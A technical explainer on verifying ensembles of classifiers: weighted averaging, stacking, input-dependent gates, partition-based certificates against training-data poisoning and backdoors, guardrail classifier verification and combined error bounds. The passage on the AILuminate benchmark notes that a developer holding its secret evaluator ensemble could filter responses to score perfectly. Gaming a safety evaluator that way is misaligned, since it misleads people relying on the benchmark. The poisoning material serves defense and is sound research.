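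Fixed, non-negative weights that add up to 1 are the safest choice, but a certificate for the combined decision usually covers only those weights. In the earlier example, where A and B score between 0.75 and 0.95 and C always scores 0.10, an equal-weight average can certify "high risk". If the operator changes the weights to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the average ranges from 0.425 to 0.525 and the certificate is void. The members' intervals still hold, so the operator can calculate the new bounds in one line of arithmetic. An operator who had verified the whole ensemble as one model would have to rerun the verifier.

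Some guarantees hold however the weights are retuned, as long as the weights stay non-negative and sum to 1. These include a label certified for every member, a range that contains every member's score, and monotonicity.

An operator who expects to retune can also prove a bound for a whole range of weights at once. At a given input x′, the combined score Σ w_i s_i(x′) is linear in the weights. If each weight has its own permitted range and they all add up to 1, the permitted combinations form a convex shape with flat sides. Every point w in this shape is a weighted mean of its corners v_k, so w = Σ λ_k v_k, where the λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. By linearity,

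s(w, x′) = Σ λ_k s(v_k, x′)

A weighted mean is never lower than the smallest number in it. So if the score at x′ is at least 0.5 with each corner's weights, it is at least 0.5 with all the permitted weights. If the corner proofs cover every x′ in a region, the conclusion holds throughout that region.

In the example, if A and B each have a weight between 0.35 and 0.40 and C gets the remainder, the permitted weights form a region with four corners. The lowest bound is 0.555, at weights of 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.30 for C, so "high risk" is certain for every permitted choice of weights.

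The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of members. With score intervals, the operator needs to check only the worst corner, which gives as much weight as possible to the member with the smallest lower bound, then to the next smallest, and so on. But joint verification may need a separate run for each corner.

The argument treats each input separately, so the weights may differ between inputs as long as they stay within the range. This does not extend to monotonicity, which compares scores at two inputs.

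### When a member fails

Removing a member means setting its weight to zero and sharing that weight among the others. For three members, equal weights are the mean of (0, ½, ½), (½, 0, ½) and (½, ½, 0). By the corner argument, if "high risk" can be certified whichever member is missing, it can also be certified with all three present. The reverse is false, because if A drops out of the example, the average of B and C may be as low as 0.425.

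A member that fails but keeps answering can do more damage, because it can support the wrong label. Suppose it has weight 1 − α, and the average margin of the other members is at least m. At worst, the failed member gives a rival class a probability of 1, so the ensemble's margin is at least αm − (1 − α). The label is safe if

m > (1 − α)/α

With five equally weighted members, α is 0.8, so the other four need an average margin above 0.25. If α is one half or less, no margin is large enough, because a margin cannot exceed 1.

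The same inequality applies to a working member without a certificate. For this reason, *MixedNUTS* (2024), which mixes an accurate network with a robust one, gives the robust network at least half the weight. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) derives certified radii for such mixtures when the robust network has a known Lipschitz constant or uses randomized smoothing. As with other averages, the proof depends on the robust network's margin.

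In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) examined failures in networks that classify MNIST digits. They trained 17 networks of each of five designs and drew 100 random five-member ensembles per design. To simulate a failure, they replaced one member with a network that had never seen three of the ten digits. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.16 percentage points, from 92.57 to 92.41 per cent, in ensembles of linear classifiers. The intact ensembles had average margins between 0.84 and 0.98, so the inequality suggests that most predictions would survive the replacement.

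Kovács and colleagues then used Marabou to look for any input on which the intact and corrupted ensembles return different labels. They encoded both ensembles as one set of constraints with shared inputs. In a second check, they compared the corrupted ensemble with its four intact members alone. They built 50 ensembles for each design and allowed 1,200 seconds per check.

Most checks on linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer found a counterexample, although the solver reported that some pairs of ensembles always agree. The counterexamples were artificial inputs, not test images, so they are compatible with the small loss of accuracy. Every check on convolutional networks, a standard design for images, ran out of memory on machines with 32 gigabytes. One of these designs required 129,792 ReLUs, units that switch between two linear formulas, compared with at most 384 for the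 networks the solver could handle.

These results don't establish that the tested ensembles survive any single failure. Each check covers replacement by only one particular network, and the verified rule differs from the tested one. Marabou could not encode the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, so Kovács and colleagues had it add up the raw scores instead. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one corrupted member can outweigh four others.

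The proofs of complete agreement are also surprising. Replacing a member normally shifts the boundary between two labels, so the two ensembles disagree on inputs between the old and new boundaries. Agreement would be more plausible on a restricted set of inputs, but Kovács and colleagues don't specify one. They do report a few errors in the other direction, where the solver returned a counterexample although the two ensembles gave the same label. In these cases, the scores differed by less than the solver's tolerance of 0.001.

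### Negative weights and weights with a different sum

Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, prove the bound Σ w_i L_i on the Lipschitz constant of a weighted average, assuming positive weights. If some weights are negative, the bound becomes

L ≤ Σ |w_i| L_i

Suppose A has a weight of 1.5, B has a weight of −0.5, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The weights sum to 1, but the ensemble's Lipschitz constant may be as high as 2, which halves the radius that can be certified for a given margin.

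With negative weights, unanimous certificates also no longer guarantee the combined decision. If A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9, both return "high risk", but the combined score is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, which is "low risk". The combined score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. To find its lowest possible value, the operator has to use the upper bound on B's score, because B's weight is negative. The corner argument still works whatever the signs of the weights, because it relies on linearity.

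Weights that don't sum to 1 are easier to correct for. If three members each have a weight of 0.2 and a score of 0.7, the total is 0.42, which is below the threshold of 0.5 even though every member returns "high risk". Multiplying the threshold by the sum of the weights, 0.6, lowers it to 0.3 and restores the guarantee that the ensemble agrees with its members when they are unanimous.

The choice of weights matters even when all of them are positive. Tholeti and Kalyani combined three convolutional networks trained on MNIST, giving more weight to those with smaller estimated Lipschitz constants. Under one attack, this ensemble classified 86.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78.8 per cent for equal weights and 38.3 per cent when the order of the weights was reversed. The best single network reached 87.4 per cent, and the bound is lowest when the network with the smallest constant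 has all of the weight.

### A trained combiner

Stacking replaces the weighted mean with another model, trained on the members' outputs. This combiner can be almost any function, so it needs its own proof. Even if every member is certified to return the same label, a combiner that receives their scores can return a different one. For example, it may have learned to return "low risk" when A scores above 0.9 and B scores below 0.6, even when both members return "high risk".

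The operator can still use the members' proofs to verify the ensemble in parts. The proofs give an interval for each member's score, and a verifier then checks whether the combiner returns the same label for every combination of scores in those intervals. With three members and one score each, the combiner has only three inputs, so this check is usually much smaller than verifying the members. Like other interval-based checks, it may fail to prove a property that holds.

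A combiner is easier to certify if it receives only the members' labels and not the original request. If every member has a certificate, the combiner's inputs stay the same throughout the region, so its output does too, whatever it learned in training. If k members lack a certificate and there are two labels, the operator has to check 2^k combinations of their labels.

Lipschitz constants offer another route. Tholeti and Kalyani show that a combiner with constant L_g gives the whole stack a constant of at most

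L_g × √(Σ L_i²)

If three members each have a constant of 1, the combiner's constant must therefore be at most 1/√3, about 0.58, to ensure that the stack is no steeper than a single member. An equal-weight mean has exactly this constant.

In the experiment, the combiner was chosen to keep the stack's Lipschitz constant no higher than that of its best member. With convolutional networks on MNIST, the stack classified 94.5 per cent of attacked images correctly, seven percentage points more than the best member. But its estimated constant was 3.27, compared with 2.48 for the best member, which the choice of combiner should have prevented. The likely reason is that the theorem uses Euclidean distances and true upper bounds, while the estimates use other distances and are averaged over sampled images. Such estimates may help in designing a combiner, but they cannot support a certificate.

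### Weights that depend on the input

A gate is a function, often a small neural network, that sets the weights separately for each input. Let a_i(x) be the weight it gives member i. For a single numerical input, differentiating the combined score Σ a_i(x) s_i(x) gives

ds/dx = Σ a_i · ds_i/dx + Σ s_i · da_i/dx

The first sum is the weighted mean of the members' slopes, and it is the only term when the weights are fixed. The second sum comes from the gate, and the members' Lipschitz constants do not bound it.

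Suppose A scores every payment at 0.8 and B scores every payment at 0.2. Because both scores are constant, both members are locally robust at every radius and monotone in the amount. The gate gives A all the weight up to €100, then shifts it steadily to B between €100 and €110.

| Amount | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | high risk |
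| €104 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | high risk |
| €106 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | low risk |
| €110 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | low risk |

Increasing the amount from €104 to €106 changes the label, so the combination is not robust there. It is also not monotone, since the score falls as the amount rises. This fall comes entirely from the gate and not from the members' slopes. Each additional euro moves 10 per cent of the weight from the member scoring 0.8 to the member scoring 0.2, which lowers the combined score by 0.06.

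The gate would not affect the combined score if A and B had the same score. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) prove a general bound in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*. For two members with equal weights and a standard gate, the extra term from the gate is a quarter of the difference between the members' scores, multiplied by the difference between the gate's two sets of parameters. Many gates instead select only one or a few members, so the combined score can jump where the selection changes. If it does, it has no Lipschitz constant.

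Switching is common in practice but often harmless. Puigcerver and colleagues found that attacks on image classifiers frequently changed which members the gate selected, yet the classifiers were more robust than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that many members are interchangeable. In two of the language models that Wang and colleagues studied, altering the input changed the selected members for more than half the pieces of text. A certificate requires knowing how much the members differ at a particular input, which neither finding establishes.

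Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, derive a certified radius that includes the gate. Let r_i be the Lipschitz constant of member i's weight, and let L_i apply to each of that member's class scores, which lie between 0 and 1. A special case of their second theorem gives

radius = margin / 2Σ(r_i + a_i(x) L_i)

Their first theorem omits the factor of 2, which makes the radius too large. For example, if a single member's class scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and each moves towards the other at a rate of 1, the theorem gives a radius of 0.5, but the scores tie after a change of only 0.25.

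For the payment of €100, the margin is 0.6 and each weight changes by at most 0.1 per euro, so the formula certifies a radius of €1.50. The label actually stays the same for any change of less than €5. The formula is sound but loose here, partly because it allows for members whose scores differ by as much as 1.

Limiting the gate's range can restore robustness without a Lipschitz constant. If A always has at least 60 per cent of the weight, the combined score stays between 0.56 and 0.80 and the label is always "high risk". Monotonicity would still need a proof about the gate, because the score can decrease within that range.

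The same approach could extend the guarantee in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Their gate mixes an accurate network with a robust one. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the combination correctly classified 85.21 per cent of unaltered images and 38.72 per cent under a standard set of attacks. They proved the guarantee only for fixed weights and tested the changing weights with attacks. If the gate always gave the robust network at least a share α of the weight, the earlier inequality would certify the label wherever that network's margin stays above (1 − α)/α.

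### Undisclosed rules

Outsiders cannot carry out these checks if they don't know how an ensemble combines its members. For example, AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots resist prompts in 12 categories of hazard, uses an ensemble of language models to label each response as violating or not violating its safety standard. MLCommons, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, keeps the exact models, their fine-tuning data and the combining rule confidential (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*).

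To prevent gaming, Ghosh and colleagues disclose only the criteria for choosing the rule, which were a low rate of missed violations and repeatable results. A developer with a copy of the ensemble could use it to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score, even though the chatbot might still produce harmful responses that the ensemble misses.

Those criteria don't show whether the rule is, say, majority vote or unanimity, so an outsider with a certificate for every evaluator still couldn't derive one for the ensemble.

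The secrecy appears to continue for the safety benchmark. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists a private evaluator for official tests and online practice tests, and open-source evaluators for demonstrations and offline practice. In June 2026, MLCommons still described the safety evaluator as "a tuned ensemble of safety evaluation models" without giving the combination rule.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It replaces the earlier ensemble of evaluators with a single model, so there is no longer a combining rule to disclose. The change was made partly because some of the old evaluators could not process long attack prompts. The paper reports that the new evaluator missed 17.1 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of acceptable responses.

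MLCommons could allow some outside checks of the safety ensemble without publishing the full rule. If the rule is a weighted average, it could publish just a range for each weight, which would be enough for the corner argument. Outsiders would also need proven bounds on the evaluators' scores, which they cannot compute while the models are secret.

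## What changes when members were trained on different data?

Training members on different data can greatly strengthen the combined guarantee or almost eliminate it, depending on how the operator divides the data. It can strengthen poisoning certificates, which give the number of training examples that can be corrupted without changing a prediction. One corrupted example can change all three of A, B and C if they train on the same examples, but only one of them if each example goes to a single member.

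### One corrupted example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, derived a certificate from this observation. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k partitions, one member trains on each partition, and the members vote with equal weight. The rule may depend only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. If the rule used an example's position in the file, inserting one example at the top would move all the others and could change every member. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seeds.

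Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes on some request and its strongest rival has n₂.

1. Inserting or deleting one training example changes one partition, and therefore at most one member.
2. At worst, that member switches from the winner to the rival. The winner loses a vote and the rival gains one, so the gap shrinks by 2.
3. After r changes, the gap is at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r.
4. If ties go to the current winner, the label stays the same as long as this number is not negative. The certificate is therefore (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down.

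With 50 members and a vote of 34 to 16, the gap is 18 and the certificate covers 9 changes. If nine members switch to the rival, the vote ties at 25 and the current winner still wins, but a tenth switch makes it 24 to 26. If ties went to the rival, the certificate would cover only 8 changes.

Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in a different partition. A certificate for 9 changes therefore covers only 4 altered examples. If the partitioning rule ignores labels, however, an example stays in its partition when its label is flipped, so the same vote covers 9 flips. Levine and Feizi's version for label flips also lets every member learn from all the images without their labels, assuming the attacker cannot change the images.

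The results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, show how much this assumption helps. The last column gives the number of corruptions at which half of all test images are still classified correctly and certified.

| Attacker can change | Members | Average member's accuracy, % | Ensemble's accuracy, % | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| Images and labels | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
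| Images and labels | 1,000 | 23.20 | 44.52 | none |
| Labels only | 50 | 89.06 | 90.89 | 25 |
| Labels only | 250 | 86.25 | 90.33 | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 75.83 | 89.02 | 392 |

A vote among k members can certify a prediction against at most k/2 corruptions, so large certificates need many members. But with 1,000 members, each gets only about 50 images, too few to learn the task without the shared images. Data with few labels are even harder to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers for items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. When an attacker could corrupt both labels and links, the paper typically used only about ten partitions and could certify hardly any predictions against even one corruption.

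The certificate does not require clean training data. If the data already contain up to 9 inserted examples, the same proof shows that removing them would not change the label. The certificate also covers backdoors, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts it into a request. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the pattern must not fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

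An attacker may need to corrupt many more training examples to force one particular wrong label than to force any wrong label. Suppose 40 members cast 20 votes for "fraud", 18 for "clerical error" and 2 for "legitimate", and ties go against the attacker. Two corrupted examples can change the label to "clerical error", but changing it to "legitimate" takes 12. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use this kind of count for language models trained on separate parts of a dataset. They certified an agent's calls to outside software against specified harmful changes, with up to 0.5 per cent of the data modified. The method takes a lot of computation because every answer requires running all the members.

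### When a member can withstand more than one flip

The certificate of 9 assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any member's vote, but the vote of a member trained on thousands of examples may be much harder to change. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, EnsembleCert, instead uses ρ(i, c), the smallest number of flips in member i's partition that would make it vote for label c.

In the 34 to 16 vote, an attacker has to switch ten members to change the outcome. If each of the 34 needs 5 flips to switch, the attack takes 50, and the certificate rises from 9 to 49. The gain depends on the weakest members. If ten of the 34 each need only one flip, the certificate is still 9, however robust the other 24 are.

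With two labels, the attacker's best plan is to switch the members that need the fewest flips. With more labels, the attacker has three ways to narrow the vote gap between the winner and a rival. Switching a member from the winner to the rival narrows the gap by 2. Switching a member from the winner to a third label narrows it by only 1 but may take fewer flips. Switching a member from a third label to the rival also narrows it by 1.

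Mohgaonkar and colleagues write this search as an integer program, a minimization in which the variables must be whole numbers. Let v(i, c) be 1 if member i votes for c after the attack and 0 otherwise. For a given rival, the program is

minimize Σ ρ(i, c) · v(i, c)

where the sum runs over all members and labels, every member casts exactly one vote, and the rival must beat all other labels. Voting for its original label costs a member no flips. Trying every combination would take time that grows exponentially with the number of members.

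To avoid this, Mohgaonkar and colleagues require the rival label to beat only the current winner. The final answer stays the same because they take the minimum over all possible rivals. If a third label ends up ahead of both, the ensemble's label has still changed, and the attack counts as a success for that third label.

The simplified program is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with the best total value within a limit. Here each member offers at most three options, each of which requires some number of flips and closes the gap by 0, 1 or 2. The attacker picks one option per member to close the whole gap with the fewest flips. An algorithm can build a table of the fewest flips needed to close the gap by each possible amount, adding one member at a time. For each rival, this takes time proportional to the square of the number of members. The certificate is one less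 than the number of flips in the smallest successful attack.

### Fewer partitions, larger certificates

The difficult part is finding ρ(i, c) for a neural network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that training a network becomes equivalent to fitting a simpler model as its layers become infinitely wide. Regularization is a training penalty that limits how much the model depends on individual examples. When it is strong and there are two labels, the prediction depends only on whether a weighted sum of the training labels is positive or negative.

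Suppose four training examples contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 towards "high risk", for a total of 10. Flipping an example's label reverses its contribution. Flipping the largest leaves a total of 2, and flipping the two largest gives −4, so changing this member's prediction takes two flips. Flipping the largest contributions first always gives the smallest number of flips. With more than two labels, the exact number for a particular label is too hard to compute, so the method uses a lower bound, which keeps the certificate sound. In the experiments, the certificates nearly matched the upper bounds.

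On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 members withstood a median of 219 label flips, counting only test images that it classified correctly. A certificate based on vote counts alone could not have exceeded 5 flips. An ensemble of 1,000 members of the same design withstood a median of 173, and the paper reports the smaller ensemble's advantage as 26.5 per cent. The difference was larger on MNIST, with 356 flips for 12 members and 82 for 1,200.

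These comparisons use strong regularization, which makes each member hard to change. With weak regularization on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. Ten members also did not beat Levine and Feizi's 392 flips, which came from 1,000 members using the same image features but a different classifier. The experiment still shows that an ensemble can have a substantial certificate without hundreds of partitions.

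Partitioning may reduce robustness. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at about 1,000 label flips, or 2 per cent of the labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 members cannot certify predictions against more than 500 flips without information about the members. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model had much higher certified accuracy than its partitioned ensemble in several other comparisons.

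That finding may be compatible with *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), which proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the limit, provided its members learn from as few examples as possible. But a constant factor can still be a large difference in practice, and the single-model results cover only label flips.

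The exact counts apply only to infinitely wide networks. A network of finite width differs little from the simpler model with high probability, but this proves nothing about any particular network. The CIFAR-10 members were very simple networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, applied to features from a pretrained network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried finite linear classifiers with another certifier and again improved on vote counts, but they tested only a few partitions because the certifier needed so much computation. All of these certificates cover label flips but not altered or inserted images.

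### Why corruption budgets add up

If the members' counts are exact, EnsembleCert's combined certificate is exact too. Flipping labels in one member's partition has no effect on the others, so an attacker can use the attack that needs the fewest flips on each member separately, and the total number of flips is the sum.

Changes to a request work differently because every member receives the same altered request. Suppose A, B and C all label a €100 payment "high risk". A switches to "low risk" at €110 and above, B switches at €90 and below, and C never switches. No amount makes both A and B switch, so the majority label is always "high risk". But neither A nor B has a certificate for changes of up to €10, and the voting condition allows for all uncertified members switching together. The ensemble therefore gets no certificate, even though its label never changes. An attacker who could instead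 switch A and B by corrupting their separate training sets could switch both at once.

Adding members also affects the two kinds of guarantee differently. If three members agree and each needs 5 label flips to change, an attacker has to change two of them, which takes 10 flips. But if each of the three has a certified radius of 0.2, the ensemble's certified radius is still 0.2, because one slightly larger change might switch all three.

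The sum is exact for one request at a time. Levine and Feizi's figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of corruptions for every test image. A real attacker has to choose one set for all requests, so far fewer predictions may actually change than those figures imply.

### What a partition certificate leaves unproved

The certificate counts training examples, but an attacker may control a source that supplies many of them. Suppose one company's fraud reports reach the operator through 20 data feeds, with small differences in wording. Corrupting an original report could corrupt one example in each of 20 partitions, but a certificate might cover only 9 corrupted examples. The operator could assign examples to partitions by source, so that each source affects only one member. The certificate would then count corrupted sources, as long as an attacker cannot forge the source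 field. Exact copies are also a problem in the label-flip version, because Levine and Feizi's theorem assumes that no image appears twice.

Anything else that the members share can also invalidate the certificate. If they all use features that a network learned from the full set of images, one altered image might change every member. The label-flip certificate rules this out by assuming that the images are trustworthy. For their general certificate, Levine and Feizi calculated even the constants used to rescale pixel values separately for each partition. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used after pretraining, so corrupted pretraining data could still affect every member.

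Overlapping partitions need a different calculation. If each training example reaches four of the 50 members, three corrupted examples can switch 12 votes and turn a 34–16 majority into a 22–28 loss. The certificate falls from 9 corrupted examples to 2. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reduce this drop in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by checking how the affected members currently vote. If three of the four vote for the winner and one already votes for the rival, corrupting their shared example can close the gap by at most 6 votes instead of 8. Adding up the largest possible effects of the corrupted examples gives a sound certificate.

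Their design makes up for the overlap by using k × d members instead of the original method's k. Each example goes to d members, so each member still gets the same amount of data on average. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy (the share of test images both classified correctly and certified) by up to 3.87 percentage points, but the operator has to train and run d times as many members. Bagging, which draws each member's training set at random, gives guarantees that hold only with a stated confidence. For 10 corrupted examples on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues cite certified accuracy below 40 per cent for methods of this kind and above 46 per cent for disjoint partitions.

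None of these certificates shows that a prediction is correct, so the operator has to measure accuracy separately. For example, fifty members that ignore their training data and always output "low risk" would vote 50 to 0 and get the largest possible certificate, which covers 25 corruptions.

### Members that specialize too much

Random partitions give every member a small sample of the same kind of data. Wong and colleagues instead trained each later member of their certified cascades only on the inputs that earlier members could not certify. This works well for a cascade, which needs only one certificate per input, but it means that few inputs have certificates from several members.

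Mangal and colleagues gave these members equal votes. In one MNIST setting with six members and a radius of 0.1 per pixel, certified robust accuracy fell from 95.54 per cent for the best member to 0.01 per cent for the vote, and ordinary accuracy fell from 98.96 to 61.68 per cent. The vote had lower certified robust accuracy than the best member in all fifteen settings they tested. By contrast, an equal vote among three MNIST networks all trained on the full data nearly matched its best member.

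The cause is that the members' certified inputs don't overlap. If each of three members is correct and certified on a different third of the inputs, no input has two certificates, so an equal vote is not certified on any input, although a cascade would appear to be certified on all of them.

Mangal and colleagues also tried learning the weights. Their procedure maximizes a smooth approximation of the number of training inputs on which the vote is correct and certified. In every setting, one member received at least 94.8 per cent of the weight, and usually more than 99 per cent. That member decided every vote alone, so the procedure in effect selected a single model. In fourteen settings, the learned ensemble had the same certified robust accuracy as the best member. In the other, on CIFAR-10, the learned ensemble reached 19.00 per cent, compared with 20.58 per cent for the best member.

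An operator with specialized members may do better to assign requests by type, such as card payments to A and bank transfers to B. The certificate of the member that handles a request then applies to the combined decision, as long as the permitted changes cannot turn one type into the other.

### Certificates for regions inside each model

Members can also have certificates for regions that cannot be compared. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verified guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. A small numerical distance has no clear meaning for text, so they defined each classifier's region using its last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes a harm score. They ran known harmful prompts through the classifier, drew a region around the resulting hidden states, and checked whether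 the final layer scores every point in that region above the threshold.

One type of region was a box, rotated to fit the directions in which the points spread out. If x₁ to x_d are a point's coordinates in the box, the final layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

and the harm score rises with z. The lowest score is therefore at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is as low as possible and each coordinate with a negative weight is as high as possible. For example, let the weights be 2 and −1, let the coordinates range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 4, and let b be 0. The lowest z is 2 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, this box contains a counterexample. The check needs only one pass through the coordinates, however large the rest of the model is.

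Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic prompts. They found counterexamples for all three, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. Ordinary testing would have found counterexamples in the single box, because it encloses all 10,000 prompts and each classifier gave some of them scores between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold in the experiment. Other counterexamples in a box may not correspond to any text, and the method cannot convert them back into prompts.

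They also fitted mixtures of bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of the probability lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, this share was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 for Llama and 55 for BERT. A lower threshold, chosen to catch all the harmful prompts in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, raised BERT's share to 100 per cent but reduced its accuracy on that set from 90 to 70.5 per cent.

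These percentages describe the fitted distributions and may be poor estimates for real prompts. At the first threshold, the Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful test prompts and the GPT-2 classifier caught 85, although GPT-2 had the higher certified percentage.

Kezins and colleagues did not study ensembles, but an operator could not combine certificates like theirs in the usual way. When members' certificates cover different changes to a request, the combined certificate can cover the changes they have in common, but regions defined as Kezins and colleagues define them have nothing in common across these models. A point in Llama-3.1-8B's region is a list of 4,096 numbers, while the basic versions of BERT and GPT-2 use lists of 768. Even when two lists have the same length, their coordinates have different meanings because the models were trained separately.

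Suppose an operator managed to certify a box for each classifier. Some prompts might fall in all three boxes, and all three classifiers would label them harmful. But to check whether a particular prompt does, the operator has to run the classifiers, which already reveals their labels. To prove that a whole family of prompts falls in the boxes, such as every paraphrase of a request, the operator would also have to verify the earlier layers, which this method leaves out.

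The percentages cannot be combined either, because they refer to separate distributions over different spaces. If the 90 per cent for GPT-2 and the 80 per cent for Llama referred to the same set of prompts, both classifiers would be right on at least 70 per cent of those prompts.

An operator could instead define one region for the whole ensemble by joining the three classifiers' lists for each harmful prompt into one longer list and drawing a box around the results. If the ensemble averages the classifiers' values of z, the final calculation is still linear, so checking one corner is enough to certify the combined decision throughout the box. The operator would still not know which untested prompts land inside it.

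## Do guaranteed error rates and calibration carry over?

A guaranteed error rate usually carries over to an ensemble as a looser bound, because the members' rates don't show how their errors overlap. Calibration, meaning that scores match actual frequencies, is usually lost when members' scores are averaged. An operator can get a tighter guarantee by testing the combined score directly.

### Every input, or a share of them

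A hazard is a request that really is high risk, and a miss is a hazard that the classifier labels "low risk". A guarantee that A misses at most 5 per cent of the hazards drawn from a stated distribution allows exceptions and doesn't identify them, unlike a proof about every input in a region. The missed hazards may all be of one type, and an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly and get through every time.

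A guarantee that holds on average over all cases can also fail on the cases someone selects for follow-up, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) warn in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A classifier that is wrong on at most 5 per cent of 1,000 requests may make 50 errors, so if it flags only 50 requests, every flag could be wrong.

### How often can the ensemble miss?

Suppose A, B and C each miss at most 5 per cent of hazards. Out of 1,000 hazards, each member misses at most 50, so the three make at most 150 misses in total. The worst case for the ensemble depends on how many members must miss the same hazard for the ensemble to miss it.

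- If one flag is enough to label a request high risk, the ensemble misses a hazard only when all three members do. Each combined miss uses up three individual misses, so there are at most 50, or 5 per cent.
- If the ensemble requires two flags, two individual misses are enough. There are at most 75 combined misses, or 7.5 per cent.
- If it requires all three flags, a single miss is enough, and the limit is 150, or 15 per cent.

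All three limits can be reached. The vote reaches the 7.5 per cent limit when A and B miss the same 25 hazards, B and C both miss another 25, and A and C both miss a third 25. Each member then misses exactly 50 hazards, and the vote misses 75.

If each of n members misses at most a share α of harmful requests, and the ensemble flags a request only when at least q members do, the ensemble misses at most nα/(n − q + 1) of them. If each member flags at most a share β of harmless requests, the ensemble flags at most nβ/q of them. Raising q therefore raises the limit on misses and lowers the limit on false alarms. The table compares these limits with the ensemble's error rates when members' errors are independent, using a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent for each member.

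| Flags required | Misses, at most, % | Misses if independent, % | False alarms, at most, % | False alarms if independent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 0.0125 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Two | 7.5 | 0.725 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Three | 15 | 14.3 | 2 | 0.0008 |

When the members' miss rates differ, the operator can sometimes set a tighter limit on the combined miss rate than the formula gives. Suppose A, B and C have miss rates of 1, 2 and 9 per cent, and the rule requires two flags. The formula gives a limit of half the total, or 6 per cent. But the ensemble misses a hazard only when at least two members miss it, and one of them must be A or B. The combined rate is therefore at most 1 + 2 = 3 per cent, whatever C's miss rate is.

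### Why independence is an assumption

If the members' misses were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would miss 0.725 per cent of hazards, about a tenth of the worst case. This is the sum of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 for exactly two misses and 0.05³ for three. The calculation assumes that B and C are no more likely to miss a hazard when A misses it. The members' separate guarantees don't establish this, and neither does training them on separate data, since some hazards may be hard for any classifier.

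For example, suppose 10 per cent of hazards are obscure. Each of the three members misses an obscure hazard with probability one half, independently of the others, and catches all other hazards, so its overall miss rate is 5 per cent. The chance that at least two members miss an obscure hazard is also one half, so the vote misses 5 per cent of all hazards and is no better than one member.

Knowing how strongly the misses correlate isn't enough to determine the combined miss rate. In this example, the correlation between any two members' misses is about 0.47. With the same individual miss rates and correlations, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent, if members only miss alone or all together, to 7.5 per cent, if they only miss in pairs.

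Studies of language models give good reason to doubt that models' errors are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models that estimated unknown quantities. A few questions with extreme answers inflate that average, and more robust measures give 0.60 to 0.69.

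Choosing members from different companies may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. The paper found more agreement between models with shared characteristics, but *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between models of the same family and other pairs. None of these experiments measured missed hazards, so they can't provide a better estimate than 0.725 per cent for a particular screen.

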